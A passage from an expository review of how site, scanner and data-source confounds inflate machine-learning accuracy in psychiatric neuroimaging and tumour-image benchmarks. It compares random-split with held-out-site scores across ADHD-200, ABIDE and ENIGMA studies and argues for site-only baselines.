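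Using the site as a shortcut can raise a model's AUC without raising its accuracy. If two sites each have 100 people, with 90 patients at one and 60 at the other, the most accurate way to predict diagnosis from site alone is to call everyone a patient. That rule ignores the site and is right 75% of the time. But ranking people by site gives an AUC of 0.70 instead of 0.5, because a randomly chosen patient is more likely than a randomly chosen control to come from the site with more patients.

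### A competition entry without brain scans

*ADHD-200 Global Competition* (Brown, Sidhu and colleagues, 2012) describes a simple classifier that one team entered in the 2011 ADHD-200 competition. It used only site, age, sex, handedness and IQ scores, without any brain scans. It had the highest accuracy of the 21 teams, 62.52%, and the most points, 124 out of 195 (a correct diagnosis earned one point, and identifying ADHD but naming the wrong type earned half a point). The best entry that used scans, from Johns Hopkins University, reached 60.51% accuracy. Calling everyone healthy would have been right about 55% of the time.

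The team's best classifier on resting-state scans separated patients from controls with 70.7% accuracy in cross-validation on 668 people. The best classifier on personal data reached 75.0%, and calling everyone healthy would have scored 64.2%. The scan classifier used each voxel's average brightness over the whole scan, which leaves out the fluctuations that resting-state scans are meant to measure. These averages largely reflect anatomy and the scanner's own pattern of brightness, so the site may have contributed to this result too.

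Sex and IQ probably explain part of the entry's success. Boys made up 82% of patients with the combined type of ADHD and 73% of those with the inattentive type, but only 52% of controls, and patients' average IQ was about seven to ten points lower. Brown and colleagues don't report how well site alone predicts diagnosis, but their breakdown of the 668 people, which leaves out 108 scans of questionable quality, is enough to calculate it.

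| Site | Controls | Patients | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York University | 91 | 97 | 52% |
| Oregon Health and Science University | 36 | 28 | 44% |
| NeuroIMAGE | 22 | 16 | 42% |
| Peking University | 116 | 78 | 40% |
| Kennedy Krieger Institute | 58 | 20 | 26% |
| University of Pittsburgh | 66 | 0 | 0% |
| Washington University in St. Louis | 40 | 0 | 0% |

Two sites supplied only controls. Even so, the best site-only accuracy is 65.1%, hardly more than the 64.2% for calling everyone healthy, because New York is the only site where patients are in the majority. The AUC is 0.69. If a researcher instead calls everyone a patient at the sites where the share of patients is above the overall 36%, balanced accuracy is 65%. (These figures are slightly optimistic, since they use the same people to find the shares and to test them.)

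The share of patients at each site wasn't stable within the project. In the competition's test data, four of the nine people from Pittsburgh were patients, compared with none of the 66 in the table. A model that treated every Pittsburgh scan as healthy would have missed all four. In Oregon the share fell from 44% to 18% (six of 34 people).

In a comment quoted by Brown and colleagues, the psychologist Russell Poldrack pointed out after the competition that successful diagnosis from scans could be based on correlates of these personal variables instead of the disease. Sex, age and site all affect a scan, so a classifier trained on images can use them even if they aren't listed as inputs.

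### Comparing the site with the scans

In *A general prediction model for the detection of ADHD and Autism*, Sen, Borle and colleagues (2018) tested how well the site alone predicts the diagnosis. They represented each person as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the site, and trained a linear classifier on these lists. It reached 66.0% accuracy on ADHD-200 and 55.0% on ABIDE, while their best models using structural and functional scans reached 67.4% and 64.3%. The paper describes both as much higher than the site-only results, which is fair for ABIDE but not for ADHD-200, where the difference is 1.4 points.

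The comparison is also rough because Sen and colleagues don't specify who was in the test of the site-only models. They tested their scan models on people kept out of training, 171 of them for ADHD-200. By Brown's breakdown of those 171 people, no rule based on site alone can exceed 64.9% accuracy, so the 66.0% reported for site alone must come from a different group. Of the 171, the scan model classified 115 correctly and the best site-only rule would classify 111 correctly, a difference too small to show that the scans added anything.

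ABIDE's sites recruited much more evenly, with autistic people making up between 39% and 57% of participants at nearly all of them. The formula gives a site-only accuracy of about 55%, in line with what Sen and colleagues measured. Most of a model's accuracy above that figure must come from something other than each site's share of patients.

A high site-only score doesn't prove that a model uses the site. Sen and colleagues dropped people from their test sets until each site had equal numbers of patients and controls. A model that only recognised sites would then score 50%, but theirs scored 69.9% on ADHD-200 and 63.5% on ABIDE, much as before. At most 120 of the 171 ADHD-200 people can have remained after balancing, so the 69.9% is uncertain by at least eight points either way, but it is still clearly above 50%. The model was therefore doing more than recognising sites. However, site and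 diagnostic information were hard to separate. The functional features could also be used to identify the site with 92% accuracy, and when the researchers removed the patterns that carried most of the site differences, diagnosis became less accurate too.

### Changing the mix on purpose

Researchers can't easily change which hospital recruits which patients, but they can change the mix of men and women drawn from each site, since any study of healthy people has both. Using their matched sample from Cam-CAN and UK Biobank, Glocker and colleagues varied how the sexes were distributed across the two studies and trained the same kind of classifier to tell men from women instead of one study from the other. They ran everything both on images aligned by rotation and shift only and on images also stretched to a standard size.

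| Data used | Rotation and shift only | Also stretched |
|---|---|---|
| Both studies, sexes matched | 82.6% | 79.7% |
| Cam-CAN only | 81.4% | 77.7% |
| UK Biobank only | 84.5% | 81.1% |
| 80/20 mix of the sexes in Cam-CAN, 20/80 in UK Biobank | 85.9% | 84.8% |
| All women from Cam-CAN, all men from UK Biobank | 94.6% | 99.0% |
| Trained on Cam-CAN, tested on UK Biobank | 81.4% | 73.7% |
| Trained on UK Biobank, tested on Cam-CAN | 78.0% | 62.2% |

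When the sexes were matched, pooling the two studies gave about the same accuracy as using either study alone. When each study supplied only one sex, accuracy on the same task rose by 12 points on one version of the images and 19 on the other.

Stretching the images removes differences in brain size, which are a good clue to sex, so accuracy on the matched data fell. But when each study contained only one sex, the stretched images gave the higher score, 99.0%, probably because stretching also makes the two studies easier to tell apart. If the same is true for disease, shortcuts will distort results most where the real signal is weakest, and the signal in a scan is weak for most psychiatric disorders.

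A milder imbalance had a smaller effect. With an 80/20 mix in one study and the reverse in the other, predicting the diagnosis from the site alone would be 80% accurate, as in the four-site example. The classifiers scored 3 and 5 points higher than on matched data, and with a few hundred people, a 3-point difference could be chance.

Glocker and colleagues trained a model to tell men from women on one study, either UK Biobank or Cam-CAN, and tested it on the other. Both studies had equal numbers of men and women, so the model could not use the mix of sexes as a shortcut. Accuracy still fell, to as low as 62.2%, because the features that distinguished men from women in stretched UK Biobank images worked poorly in Cam-CAN's.

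Tao and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which all patients come from one site and all controls from another. They trained a simple classifier on the foundation model SwiFT's embeddings of ADHD-200 scans. It was 100% accurate with controls from Peking and patients from Kennedy Krieger, and also with the sites swapped. A classifier trained on one of these arrangements would presumably misdiagnose everyone in the other. Within a single site, where the shortcut isn't available, accuracy was 77% at Peking and 72% at Kennedy Krieger.

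### Tumour images from different sources

Some public data come close to this extreme by accident. The most widely used collection of brain tumour images, on the data-sharing website Kaggle, combines three older datasets of single slices, sorted into three kinds of tumour and a tumour-free class. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, traced the images to their sources. One of the three datasets, Br35H, supplied 1,229 of the 1,416 tumour-free training images and 391 of the 400 tumour-free test images, but only 96 of the 1,200 test images with tumours. Labelling every Br35H image healthy and every other image a tumour would give a balanced accuracy of about 95% on the test set.

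Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, trained a classifier on properties of the image files, such as dimensions, file size and compression settings, without using the pixels. It separated tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 95.9%. Eight standard neural networks that used the images scored between 96.5% and 98.9%, so the best of them scored only three points higher.

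The networks can't have used the file properties, because the researchers first resized every image to the same grid. But differences in how each source scanned, cropped and compressed its images leave traces in the pixels, and the file classifier measures how much such traces could help. In one of the networks, a method that assigns credit to parts of an image traced about 28% of the evidence for a prediction to areas outside the brain, which also suggests that the network may have used such traces.

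Removing near-duplicate images, a usual step in cleaning data, left the shortcut in place because each source still supplied mostly one class. Almost 29% of the test images had a near-copy in the training set, but when Vangala and colleagues removed the duplicates, balanced accuracy changed by less than one point on average.

Vangala and colleagues also tried the file classifier on a collection of children's chest X-rays. Its balanced accuracy was 99.2% in cross-validation within the training images, but 49.6%, no better than chance, on the collection's separate test set. The shortcut was present in the training images but not in the test set, and cross-validation alone would not have shown this.

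Asare's six networks all scored between 94.5% and 95.6% on the tumour collection's own test set. On 1,675 images in a separate collection from a hospital in Bangladesh, they ranged from 77.6% to 95.0%. At least one network had learned something about tumours that carried over, but it was impossible to tell which from the original test scores.

### Shortcut learning

Geirhos and colleagues examined this problem across many fields of machine learning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the usual reference for the term. Training adjusts a network until its outputs match the labels, using any feature that helps, whether or not it belongs to the thing the label describes. In photographs, that feature is often the background. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) cites work in which networks classified the same object differently when its background changed. A test set from the same collection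 has the same backgrounds, so a network that depends on them still scores well. In brain imaging, a model can depend on the scanner in the same way.

### The site-only baseline

Any study can measure how well site alone predicts diagnosis in its data by training a classifier on the site labels. The classifier needs one zero-or-one variable per site, and it uses the same folds and performance measures as the imaging model. Those measures should include the AUC, because the site-only rule on the ADHD-200 data looks harmless when judged by accuracy but has an AUC of 0.69. The test takes a few minutes and needs no scans.

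Olivetti, Greiner and Avesani (2012), in *ADHD diagnosis from multiple data sources with batch effects*, trained a tree-based classifier on ADHD-200 using only each person's site and an identifier. The identifier is useless for people the classifier has never seen. When they split the people at random, the classifier was right 64% of the time, while calling everyone healthy would have been right 61% of the time. They also tried 14 other kinds of data one at a time, including structural scans, head motion, personal data and maps of ten resting-state networks. Only a measure of how closely neighbouring voxels fluctuate together did better than the site, at 65%. When they held out whole sites, the site-only classifier's accuracy fell to 50%.

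Vangala and colleagues recommend the file-property test as a routine check and rank it above removing duplicates. Brown and colleagues recommend a broader baseline for diagnostic studies that includes age, sex and IQ along with the site. This is the stricter test, because a model can combine the site with other information from the scan. For the 171 people in the ADHD-200 test set with known diagnoses, predictions from personal data, including the site, were 69.0% accurate, four points more than the best rule based on the site alone.

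If an imaging model doesn't clearly beat the baseline in the same folds, its accuracy isn't evidence that it detects the disease, though it may still do so, as results on the balanced test sets of Sen and colleagues suggest. A low baseline rules out only a shortcut through the sites as the researchers defined them. If a researcher enters New York University's two ABIDE II collections as one site, the baseline won't reflect that one of them contains only autistic people, but a network trained on the scans could still recognise that collection by its scanner settings.

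## How far does accuracy fall when whole sites are held out?

To measure how much a model depends on familiar sites, researchers have to score it twice on the same people, once with a random split and once with whole sites held out. ENIGMA working groups have done this for alcohol dependence, depression, bipolar disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Their data suit the comparison because each hospital runs FreeSurfer on its own scans with a shared protocol but recruited people for separate studies. Some hospitals scanned similar numbers of patients and controls and others scanned only one group, so the site can strongly predict the diagnosis.

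### Adding sites that scanned only one group

In *Predicting alcohol dependence from multi‐site brain structural measures*, Hahn, Mackey and colleagues (2020) strengthened the link between site and diagnosis in one dataset step by step. They had 150 measurements of cortical thickness, surface area and volume from each of 1,652 people, 692 of them dependent on alcohol, at 24 sites. Five sites had scanned both patients and controls, three only patients, and 16 only controls. The researchers trained classifiers on the five mixed sites, then added the patient-only sites, and finally the control-only sites.

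For the random-split score, Hahn and colleagues divided all participants into three folds at random and repeated this 50 times. For the held-out-site score, they left out each of the five sites with both patients and controls in turn and averaged the five AUCs. Sites with only one group stayed in the training data in every round, because an AUC needs both. The researchers also tested models trained on each version of the dataset on data from three sites that joined the project later. The AUCs for logistic regression, a weighted-sum classifier, were as follows.

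| Sites in the dataset | Random split | Mixed sites held out in turn | Three new sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five mixed sites | 0.723 | 0.644 | 0.717 |
| Plus three patient-only sites | 0.907 | 0.560 | 0.647 |
| Plus 16 control-only sites | 0.917 | 0.636 | 0.697 |

Adding the patient-only sites raised the random-split AUC by 0.18 and lowered the held-out-site AUC by 0.08. The rise probably comes from the site shortcut, since a random split puts people from those sites in both the training and test data.

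The AUC was lower on held-out sites probably because the model gave large weights to measurements that set the patient-only sites apart. Those measurements also vary among people at any one site, for reasons unrelated to alcohol, so they would have disturbed the ranking of patients and controls. Merely treating a held-out site as patient-only would not have lowered the AUC, because each AUC compares people from a single site and all their scores would have risen by the same amount.

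When Hahn and colleagues added the control-only sites, the held-out-site AUC recovered to 0.636. They suggest that the classifier benefited from more people and a more even mix of patients and controls, and that having more scanners in the data made it harder to use any one of them as a stand-in for the diagnosis. The classifier could evidently still do so, since the random-split AUC stayed above 0.9.

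Averages over five sites are imprecise. The held-out-site AUCs had a standard deviation across sites of 0.125 for the mixed sites alone and 0.189 after the patient-only sites were added, so the standard errors are roughly 0.06 and 0.08. The fall from 0.723 to 0.644 for the mixed sites alone could be chance, but the fall from 0.907 to 0.560 with the patient-only sites included is about four standard errors. Two other classifiers gave almost the same results.

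For the model trained on all 24 sites, the held-out-site AUC was a better forecast of performance at three new sites than the random-split AUC. The new sites contributed 382 people, 146 of them patients, with an average age of about 43, compared with 31 in the training data. The model scored 0.697 there, 0.06 above its held-out-site AUC and 0.22 below its random-split AUC. The model trained on only the five mixed sites scored 0.717, almost exactly its random-split AUC, so a random split isn't always misleading, but it became so once the site predicted the diagnosis. Adding the 19 one-group sites raised the random-split AUC by 0.19 without making the model any better at new sites.

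### Choosing measurements that carry over

Hahn and colleagues then tried to remove the measurements that a classifier could use to recognise a site. They searched for good subsets of the 150 measurements with a genetic algorithm, which starts with random subsets, trains a logistic regression on each, and scores each one by its leave-one-site-out AUC on the five mixed sites. The algorithm keeps small subsets that score well, changes them slightly, and scores them again. The researchers ran six versions of this search, took the best 200 subsets from each, and rated every measurement from 0 to 1 by how often it appeared in them, with more credit for small subsets that scored well.

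Four measurements rated above 0.8: the thickness of the left superior frontal gyrus and of the right lateral orbitofrontal cortex, the surface area of the right transverse temporal gyrus, and the volume of the left putamen. Lower values were associated with alcohol dependence. A logistic regression using only these four measurements reached an AUC of 0.768 on the three new sites, compared with 0.697 using all 150 (p = 0.0098).

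The algorithm chose subsets by their leave-one-site-out AUC, so that AUC was not a fair estimate of how they would do elsewhere. The result on the new sites is the better guide. That result did not depend on using exactly four measurements, since the top three gave 0.782, the top five 0.737 and the top ten 0.741. However, the patients in the training data were on average almost five years older than the controls. The cortex thins with age, so the two thickness measurements may partly reflect age instead of alcohol.

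### Depression

Holding out sites removed nearly all of the accuracy in classifying depression. In *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning*, Belov, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues (2024) analysed 152 brain measurements per person from 2,288 patients and 3,077 controls in 30 cohorts. After subtracting the linear effects of age, sex and head size, estimated from the controls in the training data, they trained eight classifiers. These included support vector machines (which separate two groups with the widest possible margin), several penalised logistic regressions and a random forest.

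The classifiers were tested with two sets of ten folds. One set spread each cohort evenly across the folds and matched the folds by age and sex. The other kept cohorts whole, so a fold held either one large cohort or several small ones. Balanced accuracy was between 0.609 and 0.639 when cohorts were mixed across folds, but between 0.502 and 0.527, barely above chance, when they were kept whole. The best classifier in the mixed test, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, fell from 0.639 to 0.513.

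The share of patients ranged from 23% in some cohorts to 100% in four that had no controls. Belov and colleagues list the number of patients and controls in each cohort, from which we can calculate how well the cohort alone predicts the diagnosis. The site-only rule from the ADHD-200 example here labels everyone a patient in cohorts where the share of patients is above the overall 43%, and everyone else a control. It is right about 1,512 of the 2,288 patients and 2,092 of the 3,077 controls, a balanced accuracy of 67%. This figure is slightly optimistic, but it is higher than any of the eight classifiers achieved in the mixed test.

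With a baseline this high, the classifiers could have relied on the site, and Belov and colleagues tested whether they did. They dropped the cohorts without controls, made the numbers of patients and controls equal within each remaining cohort, and repeated the mixed test. Balanced accuracy fell from 61% to 53%, so removing the link between site and diagnosis took away most of the accuracy above chance, even though the training and test data both still included people from every remaining cohort. If they equalised the groups by leaving people out, as many as 3,438 would have remained, so the smaller sample is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

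The measurements contained enough information to identify a cohort. Belov and colleagues trained a support vector machine to identify the cohort, and it did much better than the ones they trained to diagnose depression. It did best when the task was only to identify the type of scanner. Subtracting the effects of age and sex changed these results little. When the researchers removed site differences with ComBat, the mixed score also dropped to about 52%.

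The 152 regional averages could be too coarse to capture depression. Goya-Maldonado, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth*, with 2,772 patients and 4,240 controls, many of them from the same cohorts. They measured the thickness, curvature and depth of folding at about 75,500 points on the cortex. They flattened these maps into images and gave them to a linear support vector machine and to DenseNet, a deep network already trained on photographs.

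DenseNet's balanced accuracy was 0.578 when sites were mixed across folds and 0.512 when whole sites were held out. The support vector machine scored 0.551 and 0.528. Both mixed-site scores are again below the roughly 64% that the site alone would give by the same rule, and they fell to around chance when the researchers balanced patients and controls within each site. DenseNet could learn from such maps, since it told healthy men from healthy women in three large cohorts better than the support vector machine did. Finer detail and a more flexible model therefore didn't reveal a sign of depression that the regional averages had missed. Goya-Maldonado and colleagues consider it unlikely that structural MRI alone will ever diagnose the disorder.

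### Ruling out other causes of the fall

Differences in site size could also affect the comparison between leave-one-site-out validation and a random split with equal folds. Some sites are so small that their test scores are erratic, and holding out a large site shrinks the training set.

Bruin, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Structural neuroimaging biomarkers for obsessive-compulsive disorder in the ENIGMA-OCD consortium*, tested ten classifiers on 2,304 patients and 2,068 controls from 46 datasets. In a ten-fold test with the same proportion of each site in every fold, the AUCs were between 0.57 and 0.62. With one site left out at a time, they fell to between 0.51 and 0.54, and none was significantly better than chance. The researchers then mixed the sites again but gave the folds the same unequal sizes as in the leave-one-site-out test, and the AUCs returned to between 0.56 and 0.62.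 The unequal sizes made the scores vary more from fold to fold but did not lower them.

The classifiers may have relied partly on the site label, because Bruin and colleagues included age, sex and site as inputs along with the brain measurements. Those three inputs alone gave an AUC of 0.58. Brain measurements alone gave 0.61, and they also differ between scanners, so leaving out the site label would not have removed the problem.

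In *Using structural MRI to identify bipolar disorders*, from the same consortium, a linear support vector machine had an AUC of 0.715 and an accuracy of 65.2% on the pooled data, but 0.609 and 58.7% when each of the 13 sites was left out in turn. The researchers offer a different explanation for the fall. They point out that sites are not random samples of the whole group, and that accuracy tends to rise with the size of the training set.

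Training set size can explain little of this fall. The pooled test used 284 folds, so each model trained on all but about 11 of the 3,020 people. In the leave-one-site-out test, the training sets averaged about 2,790 people, only 7% fewer. A shortcut is at least as plausible an explanation, and a site-only baseline would help show whether it is the cause. The classifier correctly labelled 65% of controls in both tests, but the share of patients it labelled correctly fell from 66% to 52%.

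Reviews do not always report the lower held-out scores alongside the higher pooled ones. *What we learn about bipolar disorder from large‐scale neuroimaging*, a review of the working group's findings, describes this study with the pooled AUC of 0.71. A reader who knew only that summary would expect the classifier to perform considerably better at a new hospital than it did on held-out sites.

### When medication depends on the site

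Researchers often divide patients into more uniform groups because they suspect a disorder is too varied for one model. This can strengthen the link between site and label. In the OCD data, some sites had only medicated patients and others only unmedicated ones. Bruin and colleagues trained a random forest to tell the two groups apart and obtained an AUC of 0.78, much higher than for telling patients from controls. Using only age, sex and site gave an AUC of 0.84. When the researchers subtracted the effects of these three variables from the brain measurements, the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.59, not significantly above chance.

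Bruin and colleagues still conclude that medication is associated with widespread differences in brain anatomy. Earlier ENIGMA studies give this some support, as they found thinner cortex on average in medicated adults with OCD. But the classification results add little to that evidence. Bruin and colleagues ran the medication comparisons only with sites mixed across folds, which they chose because it had given the best scores, so they did not test whether the medication classifier works at a new site.

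Belov and colleagues ran both tests on patients grouped by antidepressant use. Balanced accuracy for distinguishing patients on antidepressants from controls was 0.716, the highest in the study, when cohorts were mixed across training and test sets, but fell to 0.560 when whole cohorts were held out. For patients not taking antidepressants, it was 0.564 in both tests.

Recruitment probably explains much of the difference. Two of the largest cohorts come from SHIP, a German study of the general population, where few depressed people take medication. In the version of the data used by Goya-Maldonado and colleagues, only 77 of the 448 depressed SHIP participants were on antidepressants. Keeping only medicated patients therefore removes most of SHIP's patients but leaves its more than 1,300 controls. Anyone whose scan looks as if it came from SHIP is then very likely to be a control.

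### A score of 98.7% for ADHD

Accuracy fell most for a network that used whole functional scans instead of measurements of anatomy. Vuyyuru, Korra and Nenavath (2026), in *Digital pathology of the living brain*, trained it on 300 patients and 460 controls from six ADHD-200 sites. They reduced each person's scan to 70 images of 32 × 32 × 28 voxels. One part of the network extracted features from each image, and a second part, a gated recurrent unit, processed the images in sequence. To make scanners more comparable, they subtracted each person's average brightness and divided by the standard deviation. This removes overall differences in brightness but leaves the spatial patterns that a coil or pulse sequence produces.

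Vuyyuru and colleagues report that their network was 98.7% accurate when each of five folds included people from every site, and 78.4% accurate when each site was left out in turn. The second figure seems slightly too high, because their results for the individual sites, which range from 65.8% in Pittsburgh to 80.2% in New York, average only about 75%, or 76% when weighted by site size. Even 75% is well above the 60.5% that a model would get by calling everyone healthy.

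Vuyyuru and colleagues attribute the gap to signals that differ between sites and happen to correlate with the diagnosis. This explanation is incomplete. Given the numbers at each site, the best rule based on site alone is right about only 65% of people in this version of ADHD-200 too. Combining site with real signs of ADHD could raise a model's accuracy somewhat above 78%, but hardly to 98.7%.

Another result points to a cause other than the site. On a single split of the same data, the network's accuracy dropped to 75.0% when the researchers replaced its gated recurrent unit with a long short-term memory unit, a closely related component. Both versions could have recognised the sites equally easily. The 98.7% is also hard to believe because Vuyyuru and colleagues cite agreement between clinicians of only 70 to 80%, and a model can't reliably reproduce labels that clinicians would assign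 differently on another day. Some form of leakage may have inflated the score, although the researchers checked that no person was in both the training and the test data.

Such a large gap isn't typical of networks that work from voxels. *Four-Source Voxel-Level 3D-CNN With Hierarchical Feature Fusion*, which also used ADHD-200, reports about 75% accuracy both for a random five-fold split and for held-out sites.

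### Average differences and individual diagnoses

A score near chance on held-out sites doesn't mean that the disorder leaves the brain unchanged. Earlier ENIGMA studies found that people with depression have, on average, a slightly smaller hippocampus and a thinner cortex in several regions. Differences of this size are real but nearly useless for diagnosing individuals. Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve with the same spread in patients and controls, and the two averages are d standard deviations apart. Its AUC is then

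AUC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The bipolar study cites differences of d = 0.15 to 0.29 for single brain measurements, which correspond to AUCs of 0.54 to 0.58. It puts the minimum for clinical use at d = 1.5, an AUC of 0.86. A classifier can do better than any single measurement by combining many of them, but the gain is limited when the measurements are correlated, and the bipolar classifier's AUC on held-out sites was only 0.61.

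Scanner differences might also hide a disease effect that a model would find if all the data came from one machine. For depression, results within single cohorts are evidence against a strong hidden effect. When Belov and colleagues trained and tested classifiers within one cohort at a time, accuracy in the larger cohorts was between 50 and 55%. These classifiers learned from far fewer people than the pooled ones, so a weak effect remains possible. They also used only structural scans, and functional scans might contain signs of depression that structural scans lack.

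An AUC of 0.61 for bipolar disorder on held-out sites (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.64) is clearly above chance, so the classifier found something that patients at different hospitals share, though not necessarily the disorder itself. The patients were on average two and a half years older than the controls, and the pooled classifier was more likely to label older people as bipolar whether or not they were. It was also more likely to classify patients correctly if they took anticonvulsants, a common treatment. Holding out sites protects against cues specific to one hospital, but not against differences in age or medication that may be present at all of them.

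The same caution applies to lists of the brain regions a model relies on most. Belov and colleagues found that several regions with large weights in their linear model matched regions from earlier studies of depression. But they had trained that model on all cohorts together, and none of the subcortical volumes that had seemed informative remained so after they removed site differences with ComBat. Either those volumes had been helping the model to recognise cohorts, or the correction erased a real effect of depression along with the site differences. The fall in accuracy is consistent with both explanations.

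The table below gives both scores for the same model, except for OCD, where it gives the range over ten classifiers. The studies use different measures, so scores can be compared within a row but not always across rows.

| Study | Data and task | Random-split score | Held-out-site score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hahn and colleagues | Alcohol dependence, five mixed sites | AUC 0.723 | AUC 0.644 |
| Hahn and colleagues | Alcohol dependence, all 24 sites | AUC 0.917 | AUC 0.636 |
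| Belov and colleagues | Depression, regional measurements | Balanced accuracy 63.9% | Balanced accuracy 51.3% |
| Goya-Maldonado and colleagues | Depression, detailed cortical maps (DenseNet) | Balanced accuracy 57.8% | Balanced accuracy 51.2% |
| *Using structural MRI to identify bipolar disorders* | Bipolar disorder, regional measurements | AUC 0.715 | AUC 0.609 |
| Bruin and colleagues | OCD, regional measurements | AUC 0.57–0.62 | AUC 0.51–0.54 |
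| Vuyyuru and colleagues | ADHD, whole functional scans | Accuracy 98.7% | Accuracy 78.4% |

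## What does the size of the fall tell us?

The gap between a random-split score and a held-out-site score combines several effects. When a site is held out, the model can no longer use that site's share of patients as a clue. The scanner is also unfamiliar, the people differ in age and severity of illness, and the clinicians diagnose differently. The model may have fewer people to learn from, and at a small site its score depends heavily on chance. Researchers often treat the gap as a measure of how far the model relied on the site. This reading fits the ENIGMA depression data, where the cohort alone predicts the diagnosis with a balanced accuracy of about 67% and the classifiers lost almost all their advantage over chance on new sites.

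ABIDE is the best dataset for separating the possible causes of the fall. Autistic people make up between 39% and 57% of participants at nearly every site, so guessing the diagnosis from the site alone is right for only about 55% of people. A model therefore can't gain much accuracy by recognizing the site.

### The fall in ABIDE

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (*ASD-SWNet*, 2024) tested four networks on 871 people, using both ten random folds and holding out each of 17 sites in turn. All four networks use the correlations between 200 brain regions. ASD-DiagNet (2019) and ASD-SAENet (2021) first compress the correlations with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input from fewer numbers. The graph convolutional network (GCN) links similar people and classifies each person partly by their neighbours. ASD-SWNet, the team's own network, passes an autoencoder's output to a second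 network that detects patterns in it.

Li and Wang (2026), in *A Dual-Stream Transformer with Self-Supervised Contrastive Training*, tested TwoTST, a network that uses both the correlations and the original time series of 963 people. They count 19 sites because they treat the two collections from each of Leuven, Los Angeles and Michigan as separate sites. Rahman, Shojaee-Mend and Hatamikia (2026), in *Multimodal Connectome Fusion via Cross-Attention for Autism Spectrum Disorder Classification*, combined functional and structural scans and report by far the highest scores.

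| Network | Random split | Held-out sites, average | Lowest and highest site |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASD-DiagNet | 69.1% | 63.7% | 47.8% and 81.8% |
| GCN | 70.6% | 64.2% | 49.3% and 71.1% |
| ASD-SAENet | 71.1% | 64.7% | 48.0% and 72.6% |
| ASD-SWNet | 75.4% | 72.4% | 63.6% and 79.4% |
| TwoTST | 73% | 66.6% | 53% and 88% |
| Network combining both kinds of scan | 84.4% | 82.0% | 63.6% and 95.5% |

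Giving everyone the more common label, autistic or control, would be right for 51 to 54% of people in these samples. All six networks did better than that on held-out sites, and their accuracy fell by 2 to 6 percentage points.

We can estimate how much of this fall the shortcut could explain. Suppose a model's scores follow bell curves with the same spread in patients and controls, with averages d standard deviations apart. If the model puts its cut-off halfway between them, its accuracy is Φ(d/2), where Φ(x) is again the share of a standard bell curve below x. With d = 0.77 that is 65%. A model that also knows the share of patients p at a site can move its cut-off to suit, and its accuracy becomes

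accuracy = p · Φ(d/2 + λ/d) + (1 − p) · Φ(d/2 − λ/d), with λ = log [p / (1 − p)].

At a site where 57% are patients, this gives 65.9%, and at a site where 39% are, 67.3%. Knowing the share of patients is therefore worth one or two points in ABIDE, and nothing at a site with equal groups. Four of the six networks lost more than five points, so most of their fall must have other causes. (A site could hide a stronger clue, for example if it replaced its scanner after recruiting most of its controls.)

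### Other causes of a five-point fall

Milder symptoms among patients at a new site can lower a model's accuracy, even on an identical scanner. If the effect size d is a third smaller there, accuracy drops from 65% to 60%.

Differences in diagnostic practice have a similar effect. Suppose a model matches the diagnoses made by clinicians at its training sites for 70% of people, and clinicians at a new site would have given 10% of people the opposite diagnosis. If these disagreements are unrelated to the model's mistakes, its accuracy at the new site is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%. The ABIDE sites reduced this problem by using standard interviews and observation schedules for autism. The problem may be larger for depression, since *Intelligent diagnosis of major depressive disorder with edge convolution and contrastive learning* cites field trials in which diagnostic reliability was as low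 as 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Training set size, by contrast, explains almost none of the fall in ABIDE. Under ten random folds, each model trains on about 784 of the 871 people. Under leave-one-site-out validation, the training set ranges from 699 people when New York University is held out to 860 when Carnegie Mellon is, with an average of 788 over the people tested.

Chance explains much of the spread between sites. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, the standard error of its measured accuracy among n people is √(0.7 × 0.3 / n). That is 3.5 percentage points for the 172 people from New York and 14 points for the 11 from Carnegie Mellon, where one more correct prediction raises the measured accuracy by nine points.

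Chance alone could explain the accuracies below 70% at Munich, San Diego, Stanford, Trinity College Dublin and Utah, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that data from these sites differ from the rest. To check, we can assume that ASD-SWNet has a true accuracy of 73% at every site, measure how far each site's score lies from 73% in standard errors, and add up the squares of these distances. Chance alone would give a total of about 16 for 17 sites. The actual total is 11, although ASD-SWNet's scores are probably averages over repeated runs, which would narrow the spread slightly. For ASD-DiagNet, whose scores range from 48 to 82%, the total is 19. Real differences between sites may exist, but these tables are too noisy to identify them.

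### Changing only the scanner's manufacturer

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, measured the effect of the scanner in seven public collections of MRI, CT and X-ray images. They divided each collection by scanner manufacturer, trained a network on each part and tested it on new patients from both, repeating the process ten times. Testing on images from the other manufacturer lowered the AUC by an average of 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT. They suggest that CT is affected least because its settings are more standardised.

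The MRI average comes from only four comparisons, and one of them accounts for most of it. A network that Guo and colleagues trained on prostate scans from Siemens machines had an AUC of 0.791 on other Siemens scans but 0.505, about chance, on scans from other manufacturers. Without this result, the MRI average would be −0.034. The prostate scans came from three Dutch centres, so the patients may have differed as well as the machines.

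The breast scans give a cleaner comparison because they all came from one American university, and because we can compare two networks on the same patients instead of one network on two groups of patients. On scans from GE machines, the network trained on GE scans had an AUC of 0.836 and the one trained on Siemens scans had 0.796. On Siemens scans, the Siemens network had 0.791 and the GE network 0.764. AUC was thus about 0.03 to 0.04 lower when the manufacturer was unfamiliar, although the results varied a lot between runs. For a classifier as accurate as the older ABIDE networks, a drop of 0.04 in AUC corresponds to about three percentage points of accuracy.

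None of these images show the brain. The networks also trained on images from one manufacturer or one group of manufacturers, whereas a model in a leave-one-site-out test usually trains on scans from many machines. The drop in performance caused by the scanner could therefore be smaller in ABIDE than in these experiments.

### Training on one kind of person and testing on another

In *Population heterogeneity in clinical cohorts affects the predictive accuracy of brain imaging*, Benkarim, Paquola and colleagues (2022) studied how accuracy changes when the people in the test set differ from those in the training set. They used functional scans of 297 people from four sites in ABIDE's two releases.

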